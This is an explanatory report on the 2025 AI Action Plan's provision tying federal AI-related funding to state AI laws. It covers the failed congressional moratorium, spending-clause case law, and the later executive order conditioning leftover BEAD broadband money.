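# The 2025 AI Action Plan's provision on federal funding for states with AI laws

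## What did the Action Plan say about states, and what had Congress just rejected?

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan). Its funding provision says that federal agencies should consider a state's AI laws when they award certain AI-related money, and should give less where those laws might make the money less effective. Many states had AI laws by then. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and Utah requires businesses in some circumstances to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) discusses these and other examples. Startups complained that they could not afford to comply with different rules in each state. Defenders of the state laws answered that Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

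Three weeks before the Action Plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years.

### Preemption and funding conditions

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for Congress, divides preemption into two kinds. It is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that override state law, and implied when courts infer the override, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once. Both kinds require a source in federal law, which can be the Constitution itself, a statute, or an agency rule that rests on a statute. A funding condition is a term that a state must accept in order to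 receive federal money. A state that rejects the condition forgoes the money, but its law remains valid.

### The moratorium in Congress

The moratorium began as a direct ban on enforcing state AI laws. On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of H.R. 1, the Republicans' large tax and budget bill. The text would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The last term covered any computation that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, which includes much ordinary statistical software. Before the floor vote, the drafters limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The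 House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

The ban was paired with a $500 million appropriation for modernizing federal computer systems, which created a procedural problem in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary term of an appropriation for the Commerce Department's own computers.

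Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to money that states wanted. His June 5 text added it to the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), the $42 billion fund for internet access that Congress created in 2021, and provided another $500 million for purposes that included AI infrastructure. The advocacy group TCAI gives the full wording in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). One subsection barred new BEAD commitments to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. Another let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, take back grants already awarded. A third contained the ten-year moratorium, now without the House's exemption for criminal laws.

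Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described the June 5 text as a condition on the $500 million. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst, disputed that kind of reading in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025), published by the Center for American Progress. She pointed out that the subsection with the moratorium did not mention money. It barred every "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws, and every state is an eligible entity, so a state could not avoid the moratorium by turning the money down. The wording supports her reading, and Cruz's next draft changed that point.

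The June 25 draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received BEAD commitments after the bill became law. Cruz's committee called the pause voluntary and said a state that took none of the new $500 million would owe nothing in return, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that claim harder to believe by praising the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI", which an optional program could hardly do.

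Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the draft still put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she used Utah as an example. NTIA had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks. The draft restricted money under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute, so NTIA could freeze the $317 million until Utah certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws. NTIA could also cancel the award and reissue it with the moratorium attached. Cruz's office replied that NTIA had already committed all the old money and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new money.

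Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the two. A state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. A state that declined the new money would face that risk only if NTIA cancelled its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and then reissued it. Bullock and Arnold also concluded that private companies could probably sue to block a participating state from enforcing its AI laws. If so, a state could choose whether to take the money, but once it did, it would be under a federal statutory prohibition with much the same effect as preemption.

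On June 26, news broke that the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision. Another draft followed the next day. Alvarez and a colleague, Adam Conner, tracked these changes in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), also from the Center for American Progress. They judged that the June 27 draft addressed nearly all their objections about the older BEAD money, though one phrase still worried them. The provision was now essentially a condition on $500 million, about 1.2% of the size of the original program.

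Cruz still lacked votes in his own party. On Sunday, June 29, he reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the moratorium to five years. It also let states keep enforcing some kinds of law, including those on child online safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists, is a law of the last kind. The difficulty was that all the exempted laws had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

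Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under the same main title, argued that the qualifier would probably defeat the exemption, because the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and a court could easily find its burden on AI disproportionate. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* was more favorable, arguing that the new words only added examples to an exemption that already covered civil rights law, product recalls and much of consumer protection. By July 1, Blackburn's office had confirmed to Axios (2025) that the deal was off.

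Cruz withdrew the compromise, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), which left the ten-year version before the Senate. Blackburn and Cantwell offered a one-line amendment to strike the whole section. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against, according to the floor log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). President Trump signed the bill without a moratorium on July 4.

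The 99-1 count exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) noted that Cruz also voted to strike the provision. The compromise had already failed by then. But opposition was still broad. Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

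The House had passed a flat ban, but the Senate never voted on that ban by itself. The provision senators struck on July 1 was a funding condition, and the advocacy group Public Citizen had already attacked the Senate's approach as "backdoor preemption". Three weeks after the Senate rejected this use of federal money, the White House revived it in the Action Plan.

### The Action Plan's text

Three officials wrote the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted in its summary that the plan's key proposals are only proposals. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, covering data center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in AI that the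 government buys. None addressed the funding provision.

The Action Plan is not an executive order and did not require agencies to limit funding, though some press coverage suggested otherwise. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, called the document a "White House order", and TechTarget reported that agencies "will be required to limit funding". A separate executive order followed in December 2025.

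The plan deals with states under its first heading, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". In AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), this section has an introductory paragraph followed by a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". The introduction says the federal government should not let AI-related funds go to states "with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but should leave states free to enact "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan includes no test for telling burdensome laws from prudent ones.

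The funding provision, which appears in the list, is narrower than the principle. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, is to work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs". Discretionary funding means grants that an agency awards by its own judgment within a statute. It excludes money that a legal formula assigns to each state, such as most federal highway aid. The agencies are to act "consistent with applicable law", so the provision gives them no new power. An agency still cannot consider a state's AI laws if the statute behind a grant does not allow it.

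Within those limits, agencies should take a state's "AI regulatory climate" into account in their "funding decisions", and should give less money where the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The second instruction ties the penalty to the purpose of the particular grant. If an agency is paying for AI diagnostic tools in hospitals, a state law that forbids such tools would plainly reduce what the grant can achieve, while a law on AI in political advertising would not. Read this way, the provision is fairly modest, and close to the ordinary care an agency takes to spend its money effectively. But "may hinder" is a low bar, and "regulatory climate" could cover a state's AI laws as a whole, including those unrelated to the grant, so an agency could also apply the provision aggressively.

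The plan lists no programs, so "AI-related" funding might mean research grants for AI or any grant with some AI in it. The second group could grow, because another passage in the plan urges agencies to make AI skills a core objective of education and workforce funding. According to TechTarget, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained that states could not tell which funds were at risk.

The plan does not name any state laws. It leaves open whether an agency should count bills that have not passed, city ordinances, or general consumer protection laws that apply to AI. The drafts in Congress did exempt generally applicable laws. OMB leads the work, but the agencies make the awards, so two agencies could judge the same state law differently. The plan does not promise notice, reasons or an appeal to a state that loses money, and it describes no way for the state to regain the money by amending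 its law.

The next item asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. The item only requests a study, but it points toward preemption in the strict sense, because an FCC rule with a proper basis in that statute could displace state law. Whether the statute gives the FCC any such power over AI is a separate question. The funding provision, by contrast, could not displace a state law even if every agency followed it exactly. The law firm Linklaters writes in *White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan "does not preempt state authority".

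### The three texts compared

The funding provision has the least legal force of the three texts. It is also the only one with no limit on the money involved and no end date.

| | House ban, passed May 22 | Final Senate text, struck July 1 | Funding provision, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Preemption by statute, in every state | Statutory condition on states that took the money | Recommendation to agencies; binds no state |
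| Money at stake | None for states | $500 million in new BEAD money; critics feared for the older $42.45 billion | No figure; AI-related discretionary funding |
| Laws covered | Laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decisions, except criminal laws, laws of general application and laws that ease AI's use | Much the same, without the exception for criminal laws | No definition; "burdensome" laws, but not "prudent" ones |
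| Duration | Ten years | Ten years | No end date |

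## Why did critics call it preemption, and is such a condition lawful?

Many of the groups that criticized the funding provision had just helped defeat the moratorium, and they saw the provision as the same proposal in a new form. On the day the Action Plan appeared, the advocacy group Demand Progress and 142 other organizations, including labor unions, Mozilla and the Brennan Center for Justice, sent President Trump a letter. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they wrote that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". They argued that states, unlike Congress, had acted on harms such as biased health care decisions, sexual deepfakes of women and girls, and chatbots that had sexualized conversations with minors.

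The groups were responding to a "reported" provision, and much of their argument concerned something the Action Plan did not contain. They warned of "total immunity", under which a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. A state that loses a grant can still enforce its laws against that company, so the warning applies to the funding provision only if states repeal or shelve their laws to keep the money. In the accompanying press release, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), Demand Progress also called the plan an executive order and claimed that both houses of Congress had overwhelmingly voted the moratorium down, although the House had passed it in May.

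Travis Hall, director for state engagement at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made a criticism that fits the text better. In StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), he said that a ban on state laws was bad but at least clear, while the Action Plan created an "arbitrary standard" under which agencies could review and revoke any discretionary grant. In Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, he gave the example of Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring and lending. He said an agency could decide that this law hinders a grant for school technology merely because the schools plan to teach students about AI.

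Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), expected agencies to use this freedom for political ends. In *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (2025), he noted that the administration had already taken back money from New York over immigration policy and from universities over student protests. Attorneys at the law firm Crowell & Moring, quoted in CFO Dive, said the government would have to write clearer guidelines and could face lawsuits if agencies withheld money that Congress had appropriated.

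### "Backdoor preemption"

The phrase predates the Action Plan. Public Citizen used it in June 2025 in *Cruz AI Moratorium Is a Decade-Long Gift to Big Tech*, meaning that the Senate's broadband version of the moratorium would make states choose between protecting their residents and connecting them to the internet. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, carried the statement that week. Opponents in the Senate used "backdoor" more narrowly. A fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website described a "built in backdoor" in the revised text, meaning the wording that might extend the new condition to broadband money already promised to states.

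After July 23, critics of the Action Plan used similar language. Venzke told Engadget that the president was trying to "impose a backdoor state moratorium through the FCC" and through new conditions on federal funds. Only the FCC request could lead to preemption, and Venzke doubted that the FCC, which regulates telephone lines, airwaves and cable television, has any authority over AI. *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was more exact. In it, Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, described an attempt to revive "some version" of the moratorium by tying federal funds to it.

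State lawmakers had objected to this use of money before the plan came out. On June 25, their bipartisan association, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), opposed the Senate's broadband version. Its officers, led by Utah state senator Wayne Harper, asked Congress to work with the states "without coercion" (NCSL press release, 2025). In August, NCSL's Boston summit considered a draft AI policy by Massachusetts state representative Angelo Puppolo. The draft, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration to "preempt state laws or undermine state authority over AI policy". It does not mention the Action Plan or grants, but "undermine" is broad enough to cover a threat to funding. NCSL's 2026 policy book contains the same wording, which suggests that the members adopted it.

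More than 1,600 legislators attended the summit, and legislators from both parties were "fiercely defending" their right to regulate AI, according to Pluribus News' *What we learned at NCSL* (2025). Roger Hanshaw, the Republican speaker of West Virginia's House, said relations with Washington in general were "getting more and more tense". This is good evidence that state lawmakers disliked federal interference, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the funding provision.

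### The case for the provision

The Action Plan justifies the provision as a way to avoid waste, and few people would object to an agency checking whether state law blocks a project before funding it.

Most supporters argued more broadly that complying with many different state laws is a burden. Hours after the plan's release, Trump told an AI summit that under 50 sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", as Construction Dive reported. A company that sells one product nationwide may have to build it to the strictest state's rules, so voters in that state in effect set policy for the others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also complained of "conflicting state-level laws" in *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025).

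Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made the fullest case. In *The AI Blueprint States Can’t Afford to Ignore* (2025), Loesel counted more than 1,000 state and local AI proposals in 2025, up from 635 the year before. Most of these were only bills. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) reported that states had passed "dozens" of AI-specific laws in three years. But a single broad law can be expensive to comply with. Loesel quoted Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, who had vetoed an AI bill because it would put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had doubts too, and urged lawmakers to revise or delay his state's AI law before it took effect.

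In *The AI Action Plan* (2025), the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, cited a study which found that compliance could make up 17% of the cost of building an AI system. The figure covers compliance with laws, regulations and ethical standards of every kind, so it does not show how much a company would save if the states' rules matched.

Loesel also cited a precedent from the 1980s, when the federal government successfully used conditions on highway money to get states to raise the drinking age. Loesel advised state lawmakers to "carefully consider the financial stakes" before they pass onerous restrictions. Critics feared that lawmakers would become cautious in this way. Both sides expected this caution to be the threat's main effect, and it could occur even if no agency ever withheld money.

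Some supporters, like the critics, linked the provision to the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute praised it as "consistent" with the moratorium in Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations*, but still wanted Congress to pass a moratorium or formal preemption. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta, told Construction Dive that without Congress, the executive branch can do "limited things" to make states change their laws.

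### How much depends on the agencies

Other observers thought the provision's importance would depend on how agencies interpreted it. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, liked most of the plan but was uneasy about this part. Its *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* (2025) warned that agencies could "reward or penalize states" at their discretion, and gave the example of a $100 million National Science Foundation (NSF) program of AI research grants to universities. The foundation also considered the provision a more political tool than the moratorium, which would have restricted Republican and Democratic states alike. Agencies run by the president's appointees could apply the provision to some states and not others.

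Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, who had co-written commentaries on the moratorium, told Bloomberg Government that the provision is "pretty narrow" if agencies apply it only to "genuinely AI-related" discretionary funding. Arnold said it becomes "a much larger cudgel" if they include broadband money. Venzke agreed that the wording allows a narrow reading, but thought it unwise to expect the Trump administration to adopt one. The broader reading is also much harder to defend in court.

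### The limits on Congress

The drinking-age law that Loesel cited led to the leading case on funding conditions. In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of certain federal highway funds from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Court did not decide whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly, because Congress may offer money to get a result that it might have no power to command. A funding condition is therefore not unlawful merely because it is a "backdoor" way to influence state policy.

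The Court set limits on such conditions, and three could matter a great deal here: the terms must be clear, they must relate to the purpose of the federal program, and the pressure on the state must not amount to compulsion. A condition must also serve the general welfare and must not require a state to violate the Constitution, but neither requirement is likely to matter much in this case.

The requirement of clear terms comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Congress had given states money for services to people with developmental disabilities, under a statute that also contained a "bill of rights" for them. The Court held that those rights did not bind the states because Congress had not clearly made them a condition of the money. It compared a grant to a contract, reasoning that a state cannot knowingly accept terms it is unaware of or cannot understand.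 The federal government also may not surprise a state with new terms after it has accepted.

Venzke argued that the Action Plan breaks this rule because it would attach conditions to existing funds retroactively. The plan's wording leaves this unclear, since "funding decisions" could mean only new awards. Either way, the plan does not define "burdensome", and an agency would have to do so before a state could knowingly accept the terms.

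The link to the program's purpose was easy to find in *Dole*. Congress pays for highways partly so that people can travel safely, and different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across state lines to drink. For AI, the link depends on which of the supporters' arguments the government relies on. If a state law would stop a funded project from working, the link is plain. Defending a condition as a way to get uniform rules weakens the link, because conflicting state laws are a problem for the national AI market and have little to do with the purpose of a grant for school computers or local cybersecurity.

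Whether a funding condition is coercive depends partly on how much money a state could lose. South Dakota stood to lose 5% of certain highway grants, less than half of one percent of its budget, and the Court called this "relatively mild encouragement". The potential loss was far larger in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, states had to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. Seven justices found the threat unconstitutional, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". Roberts also objected that Congress had used money for an established program to push states into what he saw as a new one. The Court let the expansion stand but allowed states to refuse it and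 keep their existing Medicaid funding.

The Court has never said where between those two figures persuasion becomes coercion. A threat to AI research grants would put a far smaller share at risk than the Medicaid threat did. The coercion argument would become serious only if agencies read "AI-related" very broadly and put several large programs at risk together.

### The limits on agencies

*Dole* and *Sebelius* concerned conditions that Congress had enacted. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so an agency needs authority from a statute to add a condition. Loesel's precedent, the drinking-age condition, is weakest here because Congress passed it, whereas the Senate struck the AI condition in July 2025.

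In *Artificial Authority* (2025), Donovan Estrada, a lawyer in private practice, built the main legal argument against the provision on this rule. Estrada relied on *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump*, a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In his first term, Trump had ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The government cited a statute that forbids cities to restrict the sharing of immigration information with federal officials. The court held that this statute did not authorize anyone to withhold grants, and that the executive branch may not withhold appropriated money without authority from Congress "in order to effectuate its own policy goals".

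The order in that case also included the words "to the extent consistent with law", much like the Action Plan's "consistent with applicable law". The court refused to uphold the order on the basis of that phrase, because the order's plain purpose was to withhold the money. An agency therefore could not count on the plan's phrase to protect an unlawful grant decision. But the plan is only a recommendation, so a state has little to challenge until an agency acts on it.

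Estrada considered the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2021 infrastructure law and the statutes behind federal research grants, and found none that could support an AI condition. He noted that when Congress wants a condition to apply across many programs, it writes one, as it did in Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. He also argued that the failed moratorium showed that such a condition needs new legislation. The moratorium's failure is some evidence of what senators thought, but a failed provision does not take away discretion that an agency already has.

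Two federal trial judges in Rhode Island applied the same limits in 2025, both in suits by groups of about 20 states. In June, John McConnell blocked the Department of Transportation from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transportation grants. He found that Congress had given the department no such power and that immigration enforcement had no plausible connection to the grants' purpose. In September, William Smith ruled against similar terms on Department of Homeland Security grants, which include disaster aid.

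The government has also won such a case. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department give extra points to applicants for police-hiring grants that agreed to cooperate on immigration. The court reasoned that Congress had given the department broad discretion to choose among applicants and that a city that refused could still win a grant. The ruling somewhat weakens Estrada's argument. He accepted that an agency might stretch the discretionary criteria in some grant statutes to cover a state's "regulatory climate", but thought that courts would require clearer words from Congress. Courts might require them for a condition that a state must obey, but still let an agency consider the same subject when it ranks applications.

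### Two possible uses of the provision

Suppose an agency announces a new competition for state health departments that want to test AI tools in public hospitals. It tells applicants in the notice that reviewers will give a lower score if state law does not allow the hospitals to use the tools. Each state knows the terms before it applies, and its law directly affects whether the project can succeed. A state that loses the competition is no worse off than before, so coercion is hard to argue. If the statute lets the agency choose projects by their chance of success, the agency also has the authority to consider state law in this way.

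A state could still sue, because federal agencies must give sensible reasons for their decisions. It might do so if, for instance, reviewers marked it down for a law on AI in political advertising, or penalized it for a law they ignored in another state. But the suit would challenge how the agency ran the competition, and the factor itself would probably survive. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Government that AI-related conditions on new funding for things like data centers and power generation would likely withstand a state's challenge.

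Suppose that a state accepted a cybersecurity grant two years ago and has hired staff with it. The agency now says it will stop payments unless the state suspends its law on AI in hiring. The state did not know of this term when it took the money, and *Pennhurst* forbids that kind of surprise. Bloomberg Government also quoted Venzke on this situation, saying that for a grant to be a fair contract, "you have to know what the terms of the deal are". A hiring law also has nothing to do with protecting local governments from hackers. And unless the cybersecurity statute lets the agency add terms about AI laws, the agency has no authority for the demand. Coercion is the state's weakest argument here, because a single grant is a small part of its budget, but the state can win on any one of the other three.

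Many real cases would fall between these two. An agency might wait until an old program makes new awards and state the AI condition in the notice. That would solve the problem of surprise, but it would not connect a hiring law to cybersecurity or give the agency a power that Congress had withheld.

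## What became of the funding threat after July 2025?

As far as public reporting shows, no agency has denied a state a grant under the Action Plan's funding provision, and OMB appears to have published no guidance on how to apply it. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of withholding money from any state over its AI laws (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026).

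The threat grew in December 2025, when President Trump went beyond the plan's recommendation and gave federal officials instructions. The money most clearly at risk was now leftover broadband funding, which the plan's funding provision had not mentioned.

### From recommendation to instruction

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Like the Action Plan, it does not displace any state law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a president generally cannot do that alone. A president can, however, tell federal agencies what to do.

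Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. A law is onerous if it conflicts with the order's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). That is hardly more precise than the Action Plan's "burdensome", but the list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.

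The order directly criticizes one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and claims that the ban may force AI models to produce false results. A leaked draft had also criticized California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols. Bullock thought that removing the criticism of SB 53 lowered the chance of an attack on that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

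Section 5(a) required the head of NTIA to issue, by the same deadline, a policy notice setting out which states could receive the remaining BEAD money. The notice had to make states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for non-deployment funds, which are the BEAD money left once a state has paid for its construction plans.

Section 5(b) covers other grants. Every agency must review its discretionary programs, in consultation with the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, and determine whether it may attach an AI condition to them. The condition would require a state to refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a "binding agreement" not to enforce it while it receives the grant.

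This review is much broader than the funding provision, which covered only "AI-related" programs and only state rules that might make a particular grant less effective. Section 5(b) has neither limit, so a state could in principle lose a grant for bridges because of its law on AI in hiring. Bullock put federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. However, the order requires agencies only to determine whether they may impose such conditions, and Bullock predicted that most grants would be unsuitable. The review has no deadline, and no agency appears to have announced a result.

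Section 5(a) is firmer, requiring NTIA to exclude the listed states so far as the law allows. It also goes beyond the discretionary funding that the Action Plan addressed, because Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states.

The order's funding section has no exception for child safety laws. The exception that drew attention applies only to a proposal for legislation. But the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press. Bullock doubted that this distinction would last, since states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

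### How BEAD came to have $21 billion left over

In June 2023 NTIA assigned each of 56 states and territories a share of BEAD's $42.45 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* describes the two plans each state then submitted. The initial proposal identifies the homes and businesses eligible for service, and the final proposal specifies how the state will spend its money to connect them. Internet companies bid for the work, and the state passes the money on to the winners.

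NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) changed the program's rules in June 2025. The Biden administration had preferred fiber-optic cable, which is fast but expensive to lay across rural land. The new rules favored the cheapest adequate technology, including satellites, and required states to run another round of bidding, which the Trump administration called the "Benefit of the Bargain". The approved plans left about $21 billion unspent, roughly half the program's funding.

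Arielle Roth, who heads NTIA, credits the new rules for the surplus. Democrats in Congress call the change a favor to Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells satellite internet. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey said the change had raised costs for the people connected.

States had expected to spend leftover money on related needs. The 2021 law lets them connect institutions such as schools and libraries, wire apartment buildings, map coverage and help people get online. It also permits "any use determined necessary" by NTIA to further the program's goals. But the June 2025 notice withdrew approval for every non-deployment use, including workforce training and digital literacy, according to TIA's *Understanding the New BEAD Rules*. NTIA had therefore frozen the money six months before Trump tied it to AI laws.

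### The legal case against the BEAD condition

Bullock's basic objection is that Congress divided BEAD money among the states by formula and did not authorize NTIA to withhold it for unrelated goals. The clause on "any use" does not obviously help the administration, because it covers how the money may be spent, while the order restricts which states may receive it. Unlike the last drafts of the Senate's moratorium, the order also puts at risk money already assigned to states.

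The administration argues that AI and broadband are connected. NTIA was to explain in its notice how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens the construction of BEAD networks, the growth of AI applications that need fast connections, and the goal of universal service. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a law that makes AI companies disclose information would hardly affect anyone's ability to lay cable. The argument about AI applications is somewhat stronger, because people have more reason to pay for fast internet when they can do more with it, but it would also justify a funding condition aimed at almost any state law that affects online business.

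A state that sued would have a recent precedent. In November 2025, the Rhode Island court that had blocked the immigration terms on transportation grants issued a final ruling against them, partly because they were "arbitrary and capricious", meaning the department had not given adequate reasons for them.

BEAD's own statute makes such a suit harder. One subsection exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind the "arbitrary and capricious" claim. Another, in essence, lets a court reviewing a decision under the BEAD law overturn it only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that NTIA had acted outside the BEAD law altogether, so its protections do not apply. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but the exception is narrow. Bullock gave states "at least a decent chance" and said nobody knew for sure.

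BEAD's general grant terms may give NTIA another way to put pressure on states. The November 2025 version (NTIA, 2025) lets the government end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", but only "to the extent authorized by law", so the question of authority would come up again.

Bullock also pointed out that the threat could work even if it was illegal. A lawsuit might hold up a state's money for years, and some legislatures might drop a bill to avoid the wait.

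### A year of missed deadlines

Days before the March 11 deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review comments from listening sessions on how states might use the leftover money. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that NTIA released neither its guidance on those uses nor the notice about AI laws.

On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had neither completed nor announced its list of onerous laws or the broadband conditions. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, and Commerce did not respond to questions. Some websites wrongly say that the department published the list on March 11, but there is no reliable report that it has appeared even since April 24. Without the list, no state has an onerous AI law in the order's sense, so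 NTIA has no states to exclude.

Also in April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan for the leftover money within two months. On June 30, Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer". Asked about the AI condition, Roth described a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but said there was "no final decision". Roth promised that the result would "comply with the law". Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Matsui has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) covered the hearing.

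On September 3, NTIA published a notice on another subject, opening a second round of construction for homes and businesses that the first round had missed, for instance because a map was wrong or a company had defaulted. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) quotes NTIA as saying that "other uses of BEAD funding will be addressed in subsequent guidance" and mentions no condition about AI laws. The order did not clearly call for such a condition here, since its ban covers non-deployment funds and this round pays for construction.

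The new round may leave less money to which an AI condition could apply. NTIA will give each state its average cost per location from the first round, multiplied by the number of new locations, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round*. ACLP, a research institute on communications policy, estimated that this could cost about $5.3 billion and leave almost $16 billion. The cost could be lower, because NTIA's internal count was only about 477,000 locations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*.

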